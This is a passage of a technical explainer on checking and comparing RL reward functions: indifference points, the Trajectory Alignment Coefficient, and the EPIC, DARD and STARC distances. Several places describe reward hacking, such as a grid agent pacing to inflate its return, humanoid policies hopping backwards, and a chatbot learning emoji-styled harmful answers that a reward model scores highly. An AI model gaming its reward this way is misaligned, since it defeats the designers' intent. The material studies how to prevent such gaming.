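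The two functions that had passed the crash test did badly here. One, from work on crossing intersections with a blocked view, had an indifference point of 0.11 km per collision. The other, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, had an indifference point of 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied the risk by 37 to allow for drunkenness. Even the LeTS-Drive function would favour driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as they estimated for these drunk teenage drivers, and none of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than that.

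The factor of 2,000 is very rough. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police. LeTS-Drive was tested on trips that Knox and colleagues took to be 40 metres long, and shorter trips mean fewer kilometres per crash at the same p. Counting crashes per trip removes the effect of trip length. The LeTS-Drive function's indifference point is about one crash in 26 trips, still far more than any passenger would accept.

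The factor of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. To require the same distance per collision in the example with 10 km trips, the designer would have to lower the return for a crash from −50 to about −2,000. With a penalty that large, an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it as the agent improves until it reflects the harm done by a crash, which is the same however well the agent drives.

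Comparing gambles also reveals faults that are hard to see in single trips. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway has the same expected reward, 0.5, as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the service that cancels.

### Editing out the bad behaviour

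When a trained agent does something undesirable, the reward function may be encouraging it, or the agent may have learned badly. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the trajectory that contains the behaviour, changing the trajectory as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and estimating the return again. If the original trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

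In a grid world from Knox's lecture, an agent should reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and a designer gives it +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Suppose the agent starts four squares away, steps back once, returns, and then walks to the goal. It takes five steps towards the goal, so its return is 5, compared with 4 without the detour. The detour therefore scores higher than the direct route, and pacing back and forth for longer would score higher still. If every step gave a reward of −1 instead, the detour would lower the return from −4 to −6.

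The edit needs no training, but somebody has to notice or imagine the bad behaviour first. The driving papers contained no catastrophic loopholes. Knox and colleagues suspect that the designers had seen the obvious ones during trial and error and removed them by tuning, which would leave mostly faults that are harder to spot.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The sanity checks can show that a reward function is wrong, but a designer choosing between two imperfect functions also wants to know which is closer to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of gambles over trajectories, and the evaluator compares the same pairs by expected return. The coefficient is

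$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree and Q the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ counts pairs that only the person ties. The formula is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

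We can add a fourth option to the earlier example with returns of 10, 0 and −50. This option has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Option | Expected return | Rank by return | A cautious person's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Idling | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

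Four options make six pairs. The person and the reward function disagree only about the order of the gamble and idling, so P = 5, Q = 1 and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Ties can lower the coefficient for pass/fail rewards such as the coding agent's. Suppose a reviewer ranks four patches from best to worst, and the tests pass the best two and fail the others. The reward matches the reviewer's order on four of the six pairs and ties the other two. With P = 4, Q = 0 and X₀ = 2, the coefficient is 4/√24, or about 0.82. A pass/fail reward therefore can't reach 1 against a strict ranking of more than two attempts, even if it never scores a worse attempt above a better one.

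The coefficient does not require a known correct reward function, unlike several measures of the distance between reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, for tasks that never end, it stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number or adds a constant to every reward. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, the term −Φ(s₀) that shaping adds to the return can differ between the options and reverse their order.

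The calculation takes little compute, so it can save long training runs. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write batches of reward functions for a racing game in which a production-level agent takes about ten days to train. They scored each function against preferences collected in earlier rounds and trained agents only on the functions with the highest coefficients. A model produced those preferences by comparing videos of the agents, so the coefficient measured agreement with that model's judgements of the driving.

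### Whether the coefficient helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water and spend as much time as possible not hungry. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings.

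When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and the chart. Average workload ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. Participants also chose faster, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured time didn't include ranking the trajectories.

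The study was an easy test of the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, the same measure that decided which reward function was better. The gap between the two functions was also large in 11 of the 12 pairs, where agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with roughly 30 to 52 for the better one. The experiment is good evidence that practitioners struggle to judge a reward function by reading it, but it does not test how well the coefficient works with a real person's ranking.

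The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements and a harder task. The researchers asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs. Five participants saw the return their weights gave to each trajectory, and the other six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights.

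Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that didn't (p = 0.042). Reported workload was about 30% lower with the coefficient. The individual results show how fragile the first comparison is:

| Coefficient of final reward function | Landings on the pad | Participant saw the coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
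| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.24 | 0% | No |

The second group's entire 20% comes from one person. The coefficient also predicted training results poorly in the middle of its range. Of the four reward functions that scored between 0.61 and 0.68, two produced agents that almost always landed on the pad and two produced agents that never did. All three functions that scored below 0.5 failed, so a low score looks more informative than a moderately high one.

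One reason for this is that the coefficient doesn't measure how easy a reward function is to learn from. The designer of the function that scored 0.73 set seven of the weights to zero and gave 1,000 points for a safe landing. This function ranks many pairs of clips correctly, but it gives an agent no guidance before its first landing and no reason to choose the pad over the ground beside it.

Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights an average of 44 times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore let a program choose the weights. The coefficient moves in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for the usual training methods, so they replaced the agreement on each pair with a smooth approximation:

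$$y\tanh\big(\alpha\,[G(\xi_1)-G(\xi_2)]\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the person prefers ξ₁ and −1 if she prefers ξ₂, and a larger α makes the curve more like a step. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard method for learning from preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. A designer who fits a reward function this way needs new comparisons to test it, because the program has already maximised agreement on the old ones.

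### Which trajectories to compare

The coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories are compared. If the gamble in the driving example had an 80% chance of success, its expected return would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. The reward function would then rank it below idling, as the person does, and the coefficient would be 1 instead of 0.67, even though the reward function hasn't changed. A gamble shows that the reward function tolerates more risk than the person only if its chance of success is above the indifference point of 5/6 but low enough that the person still prefers idling.

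Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing different kinds of trajectories. For Hungry-Thirsty they used 12, four each from agents with low, medium and high scores. To check whether 12 were enough, they scored 54 reward functions with 12 trajectories and again with 1,200. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83, so, ties aside, they put a pair of reward functions in the same order about 91% of the time. With 25 trajectories instead of 12, the correlation was 0.93. These figures come from one small grid world, and a task with more ways to fail would presumably need more trajectories.

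Sampling more trajectories from the same source may still miss the dangerous ones. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, calculated the coefficient from 500 trajectories in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving. They collected these trajectories while training agents on the known correct rewards used for comparison. This training gave the agents no incentive to look for loopholes in the reward function under test, so a loophole could be absent from all 500 trajectories and have no effect on the coefficient.

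Their method for building reward functions suggests comparing trajectories that nobody has recorded, as a partial remedy. A language model first proposes measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. A program then makes up totals for each feature, and a person judges which of two imagined outcomes is better. The program picks pairs that the remaining candidate reward functions rank differently, and it varies at most two features at a time to make the choice easier. Testers can ask about disasters without causing them, although many of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible.

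The coefficient also weights every pair equally. Ranking a fatal crash above a parked car lowers the score no more than reversing two nearly identical safe trips. A designer who cares about rare disasters should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, most participants liked the version with the chart best, and one said it let them see exactly which trajectories were misaligned.

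Short clips are easier to watch than whole trajectories, but they can mislead. A person may judge a clip by what happens in it or by how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. A car that brakes early to avoid a jam looks worse by the first standard than by the second. Models of human preference differ in which standard they use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses whole trajectories. It notes that the models it considers coincide for whole trajectories that start and end in the same state, if the environment involves no chance.

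### Whose ranking to use

A reward function puts all outcomes in a single order, but people's preferences don't always form one. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match more than two of the three choices, and the coefficient can't exceed 1/3. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the human ranking contains no such cycles. In practice, a low coefficient may be caused by problems in the ranking, and asking the person to repeat some comparisons is an easy way to check.

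Occasional labelling errors do less harm than consistent disagreement. For their smooth version of the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues prove that random errors don't change which reward function is best in the limit of large α. The proof requires that each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and that at least one of the reward functions being considered fits all the correct labels.

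No reward function can match the preferences of two experts who disagree. If a passenger prefers the faster of two drives and a pedestrian the slower, any reward function that ranks one drive above the other will conflict with one person's preference. Pooling their answers adds one agreement and one disagreement, which cancel in the score's numerator, so the conflict doesn't show in the score. Both studies used a single ranking and left multiple experts to future work. Knox and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing outcomes on which they expected everyone to agree. This makes a failure hard to dispute but leaves contested trade-offs untested, such as how much delay a passenger should accept for a pedestrian's comfort.

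## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

When a trusted reward function already exists, a researcher can compare another one with it directly, without training an agent on either or collecting the human rankings that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires. For example, she might check whether a reward model trained on human ratings has learned the same thing as the reward function written by the designers of a simulated robot task. The obvious method is to compute both rewards for the same transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) and measure the difference.

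Comparing two reward functions by their values can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that two functions can also have almost the same values and rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying one reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces such a pair.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Potential-based shaping, the provably harmless kind of extra reward described earlier, also changes the numbers but not the best policy. Combined with scaling, it replaces the reward $R_A$ for a move from s to s′ with

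$$R_B=\lambda R_A+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where λ is any positive number and Φ is the potential. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two reward functions equivalent if this formula connects them. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies whatever the starting states and whatever the effects of the actions. The formula also covers adding a constant c to every reward, which corresponds to a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state.

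Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that for any other kind of addition, there is some reward function and some environment in which none of the old optimal policies remains optimal. Reward code written by language models often includes such additions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so they are not guaranteed to keep the old optimal policies optimal. For example, a bonus collected at every step can give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

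### EPIC in three steps

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores scaling and shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The first step, canonicalisation, removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount, so it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

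The second step computes both canonical rewards on transitions from a coverage distribution, such as the moves of an agent acting at random, and finds their Pearson correlation ρ. Correlation ignores scale. The third step converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

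Suppose there are two states, x and y, and the agent can move from either state to either state. $R_1$ gives a reward of 1 for arriving in y. $R_2$ adds shaping to $R_1$, with a discount factor of 0.5 and potentials of 0 for x and 2 for y.

| Move | R₁ | Shaping | R₂ | Canonical R₁ | Canonical R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x to x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
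| y to x | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under $R_2$, the reward for moving from x to y is 2. If each state and action has equal weight, the average reward is −1 for actions taken in y, 1 for actions taken in x and 0 overall, so the canonical reward for the move is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The raw rewards of the two functions have a correlation of 0.71, which would give a distance of 0.38. Their canonical rewards are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. This is correct because under both functions the agent should go to y and stay there.

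A third function that gives a reward of 1 for every change of state has canonical rewards of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their correlation with the canonical rewards of each of the other two functions is 0, so the third function is at a distance of 0.71 from both.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the optimal policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

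$$J_A(\pi_A)-J_A(\pi_B)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two policies. At no time step may either policy make a transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution.

The loss shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only for distances below 1/(8K). This threshold is 0.125 even with perfect coverage (K = 1). In a grid of 100 squares with four actions and uniform coverage, K could be as high as 40,000, which would lower the threshold to about 0.000003. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary distances such as 0.05 or 0.4 are informative.

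The main experiment used PointMaze, in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions by different methods. Two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They also wrote a function, Mirage, to defeat the distance measure. They measured each function's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, then trained new agents on it in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

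| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
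| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances clearly separate the two good learned functions from the two bad ones, although four functions in one small maze are limited evidence. AIRL also trains a policy alongside its reward function, and those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. A researcher who evaluated only those policies would have approved two reward functions even though agents trained on them from scratch perform very badly.

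The Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert agents rarely or never go there, so only the mixture reveals the difference. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

Correlating the returns of whole trajectories is simpler than EPIC, but shaping distorts this measure when the starting state varies, as it does the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. In a task where an agent moves along a line, correlating returns gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. EPIC is also quick to compute, and a rough version of that comparison took 17 seconds.

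### DARD and impossible transitions

In the canonicalisation formula, S′ does not depend on s, so computing EPIC requires the reward for moving from any state to any other, even if the agent can't make that move. For example, it may require the reward for a home robot moving instantly across a room. A hand-written formula can usually supply a sensible value, but a learned reward model's output is arbitrary because its training data contains no such transitions.

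Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, changed the averages to avoid this problem. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s, and S″ one that it can reach from s′. A simulator or a learned model of the environment supplies these states. The remaining steps are the same as in EPIC.

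In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward function that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward, yet its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC, compared with 0 under DARD.

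They also compared two learned reward functions for a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on the one learned from reward labels had an average return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for agents trained on the one learned from preferences. With random moves as coverage, the better function had the larger EPIC distance from the true reward (0.182 against 0.165). DARD ranked the two correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, but the gap was small given the large difference in returns. With an expert's moves as coverage, the better function's DARD distance rose to 0.184. It would be unwise to set a passing score for DARD on this evidence, even if its rankings are sound.

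DARD needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its result may not hold if the environment changes. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes tiny steps and the reward is its distance from the goal. The averages then cancel most of the reward and leave the noise.

DARD also does not completely avoid impossible transitions, because its last term pairs a state near s with one near s′. Skalse and colleagues give a counterexample with three states that the agent must visit in a fixed loop. Two reward functions both give zero reward for every possible transition but differ on impossible ones. Their DARD distance is above zero, even though no agent could ever experience a difference between them.

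### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, that depend only on how reward functions rank policies in a given environment. The first step removes shaping and one more harmless difference. An agent chooses its action but not the outcome, so an action that pays 10 half the time and 0 otherwise is worth the same as one that always pays 5. The canonicalisation they recommend for practical use is

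$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where S′ is the state that follows action a, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return from state s under some fixed policy π, such as moving at random. The second step divides the canonical reward by its size, and the third measures how far apart the results are:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

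The evaluator can choose the measure of size n and the distance m, within limits.

In the two-state example with random moves, the values of x and y are both 1 under $R_1$, and 1 and −1 under $R_2$. Both functions again canonicalise to −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.

Skalse and colleagues set two standards for a distance between reward functions. It is sound if a small distance guarantees low regret. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, for any two policies with $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

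$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

If the distance is sound, then when an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under $R_2$, its loss under $R_1$ is at most proportional to the distance. A sound distance is therefore never small when $R_2$ is a dangerous substitute for $R_1$. The distance is complete if, for any two reward functions, some such switch loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance, which means it is never large when the substitute is harmless.

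They prove that every STARC metric meets both standards when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They also prove that any two distances that meet both standards agree up to constant factors, which leaves little room for a fundamentally better one. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 can correspond to different amounts of regret in different environments.

EPIC meets neither standard. Its regret bound is correct, but it depends on the size of the individual rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. Suppose two reward functions for a small environment both give a reward of 1,000 for a jump that the agent can never make, and give opposite rewards, +1 or −1, for the moves it can make. The shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, yet the best policy under one function is the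 worst under the other. EPIC is also incomplete, because some pairs of reward functions rank policies identically in every environment and still have a distance above zero.

Gleave and colleagues had already acknowledged that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no distance can give one for arbitrary environments. For example, if actions have no effect on what happens next, every policy earns the same reward and no reward function can do harm. This argument doesn't apply to STARC, which uses the rules of one particular environment. An evaluator who expects those rules to change has a reason to prefer EPIC. In one 3 × 3 grid, two of Gleave and colleagues' reward functions have the same optimal policy if every step goes where the agent intends, but different ones if the agent can slip. EPIC puts them 0.27 apart, which is a useful warning if the agent can slip in the real environment.

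To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric most like them. Changing how that metric measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's canonicalisation, one such change lowered the correlation to 0.052, so evaluators should report these choices along with the result.

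Karwowski and colleagues studied how continued training on a proxy reward can start to lower the true return. This happened less when the proxy was closer to the true reward. They explain the decline by the angle between the two reward functions, which STARC metrics also measure, up to constant factors.

### Estimating distances in large environments

The theorems assume the distance is calculated exactly, which is possible only in small environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC metric for a simulated robot arm by sampling. On this metric, identical reward functions are 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41, and opposite ones 2.

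| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
| --- | --- |
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The opposite reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think it isn't because the calculation sums absolute values, so errors add up instead of cancelling. An estimate like this can be used to rank several candidates, but not to show that any of them is close to the true reward function.

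Missing data cause similar problems for EPIC. An agent that moves one square at a time in a 10 × 10 grid can make at most 400 of the 40,000 transitions in the formula. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect in an environment with eight states, where they added shaping to a true reward that was always 1. The correct canonical reward was 0. With every transition available, EPIC's estimate was 0 in all 1,000 simulations. The standard deviation of the estimates was 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

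Their own measure adds further averages, chosen so that most of the transitions it needs are ones that agents make. They tested it by matching reward functions to the agents that had produced them, in settings from StarCraft II to hospital records. It was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons. In StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, it matched 76.5% of the reward functions correctly, compared with 67.4% for EPIC. This shows that it identifies similar reward functions better than EPIC does, but they did not test whether it predicts how well an agent will perform after training.

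Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the computation STARC requires, because estimating $V^{\pi}$ in a large environment means training a neural network, and these measures were meant to avoid training. Skalse and colleagues say STARC needs little computation. The network only has to learn the value of one fixed policy, which is usually easier than finding a good policy, but an evaluator would have to repeat the training for each reward function.

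### Text environments and language models

When a language model writes a single reply, the prompt is the starting state and the whole reply is one step. Shaping then adds the same constant to the reward of every reply to a given prompt. Reward models trained on human preferences contain such constants. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) explains that their usual training objective depends only on differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts need not share a scale.

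A comparison that pools all prompts can therefore mislead. Suppose one reward model scores three replies to each of two prompts as 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same scores for the second prompt but 11, 12 and 13 for the first. The pooled correlation is 0.16, which converts to a distance of 0.65. Within each prompt, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. The comparison within prompts is the right one for group relative policy optimisation, because that algorithm compares each reply only with others for the same prompt, so the two models would have the same effect on training.

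In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use a STARC score in this one-step setting. They trained a language model to be less toxic, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward. Because they knew the true reward, they could compute the score, which amounts to how well the recovered reward fits the true one after the best rescaling and shift.

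*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for tasks with many steps, built from 2,454 trajectories in five text environments, including household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. A model reads the goal and the steps so far and estimates progress from 0 to 1. A reward model trained only on the household tasks had an average distance from the reference of 0.21 on those tasks but 0.62 on shopping, not much better than the 0.71 of an uncorrelated guess. Training on all five environments reduced the overall distance to 0.28.

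Shen and colleagues call their measure EPIC distance, but they skip canonicalisation and correlate the two series of rewards within each trajectory. Skipping canonicalisation is legitimate if the reward depends only on the state reached, since it then just subtracts a constant. Correlating within trajectories is a bigger change. Suppose a model scores a failed attempt 0.9 throughout and a successful one from 0.1 up to 0.2. It would match the reference perfectly on the success. On the failure, the reference is zero at every step, so the correlation is undefined and the score depends on the evaluator's convention. A low distance on this test suggests that a model tracks progress within an attempt, but a training reward must also rank successes above failures.

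### The need for a reference

These measures compare two reward functions, so they show how good one is only if the other is correct. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for offline evaluation when true rewards are available. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a typical example. Its reward models judge images of a simulated task that already has a programmed reward, and their EPIC distances to that reward fell after fine-tuning.

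Even with a reference, these distances don't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that a robot reward given only for completing the task can match the designer's intent well and still be too sparse for efficient learning. The EPIC distance between such a reward and a shaped version of it is 0, although an agent may learn much faster from the shaped one.

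The reference reward function may also be flawed. The same paper tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot and revises it after seeing how a trained policy performs. On two tasks that required a humanoid to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A reward function at distance 0 from such a reference would have the same flaw.

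Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to manage without constant access to a true reward. If it is expensive to compute, an evaluator can build a cheaper proxy $R_P$, establish once that it lies within ε of the true reward $R$, and compare each new function $\hat{R}$ with the proxy:

$$D(\hat{R},R)\le D(\hat{R},R_P)+\varepsilon$$

If there is no true reward, a researcher can train several reward models by different methods and see which ones cluster together. The argument is that a large cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar answer. This argument is weaker if all the models learned from the same human ratings, since they may agree because they all learned the raters' mistakes.

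## How much an environment and its tests cover

The distance between two reward functions depends on which transitions the evaluator compares, which is why two of the three coverage distributions failed to expose the Mirage reward. Other tests can also reveal faults only in what they cover.

Suppose a builder makes a simulated phone on which agents practise, and one task is to delete an alarm. Its coverage can be good or bad in several respects:

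- the state-action pairs (a situation and an action taken in it) on which somebody has checked the reward, such as pressing "delete" with the wrong alarm selected
- the correct solutions that the grader accepts, such as deleting the alarm with a long press or from its edit screen
- the data on the phone, such as other alarms in the list
- the features of its applications, such as a stopwatch beside the alarms
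- the range of tasks and difficulty, such as whether the agent also practises with calendars and messages, and how often it succeeds.

### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually test a learned reward model by measuring its average error on data similar to its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a low average error guarantees that an agent trained with the model will behave well. They call it an error-regret mismatch when the reward model is accurate on its data but the policy that maximises its reward has high regret under the true reward.

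A mismatch can arise because training changes what the agent does. An average weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the data, so a large error on a rare pair hardly affects it. But if the error gives a rare behaviour a high reward, training makes that behaviour common. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary prose but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could mistakenly give a harmful answer with emojis a high reward, and the chatbot could learn to write answers like it.

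If the data include every pair at least occasionally, a small enough average error does guarantee low regret. Fluri's summary gives a sufficient condition:

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}{\max R-\min R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here ε is the reward model's average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, L is the regret the designer will tolerate, and D(s,a) is the share of the data that falls on action a in state s. The formula contains the minimum of D, so the least-covered state-action pair limits the permitted error, however well the data cover the others.

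Suppose there are a million equally likely pairs and the designer will tolerate a regret of 0.1. The terms that involve γ, J and R together equal at most 1/√2, because no policy can earn more than the highest reward at every step or less than the lowest. Even in this most favourable case,

$$\epsilon<\frac{0.1\times10^{-6}}{\sqrt2}\approx 7\times10^{-8},$$

or about 7 in 100 million. At that level, even if all the error fell on one pair, the reward for that pair would be wrong by only 7% of the range. An average error of 1% sounds small, but it would allow 10,000 pairs to be wrong by the whole range. A cleverer proof could not relax the condition much, since Fluri and colleagues show that it is tight up to a factor of √2.

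Collecting different data doesn't always help. Suppose the permitted average error is 1%, and a chatbot could give harmful answers in 100 styles that don't overlap. However the designer divides the data among them, at least one style gets no more than 1% of it. A reward model could rate every answer in that style as excellent and still stay within the 1% limit.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the agent close to the original model. Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't remove the problem. For chatbots, their result applies when every prompt has some bad answer that the original model is very unlikely to give. They expect this condition to be common, because language models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible replies.

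This is a worst-case analysis. The definition counts a data distribution as unsafe if even one reward model could fit it well and still lead to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause. The theorems show that a 1% error doesn't rule out failure, but they don't predict that a reward model with that error will fail. An evaluator can learn more by also measuring the error separately on rare kinds of behaviour.

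### Leaving parts out of a simulated phone

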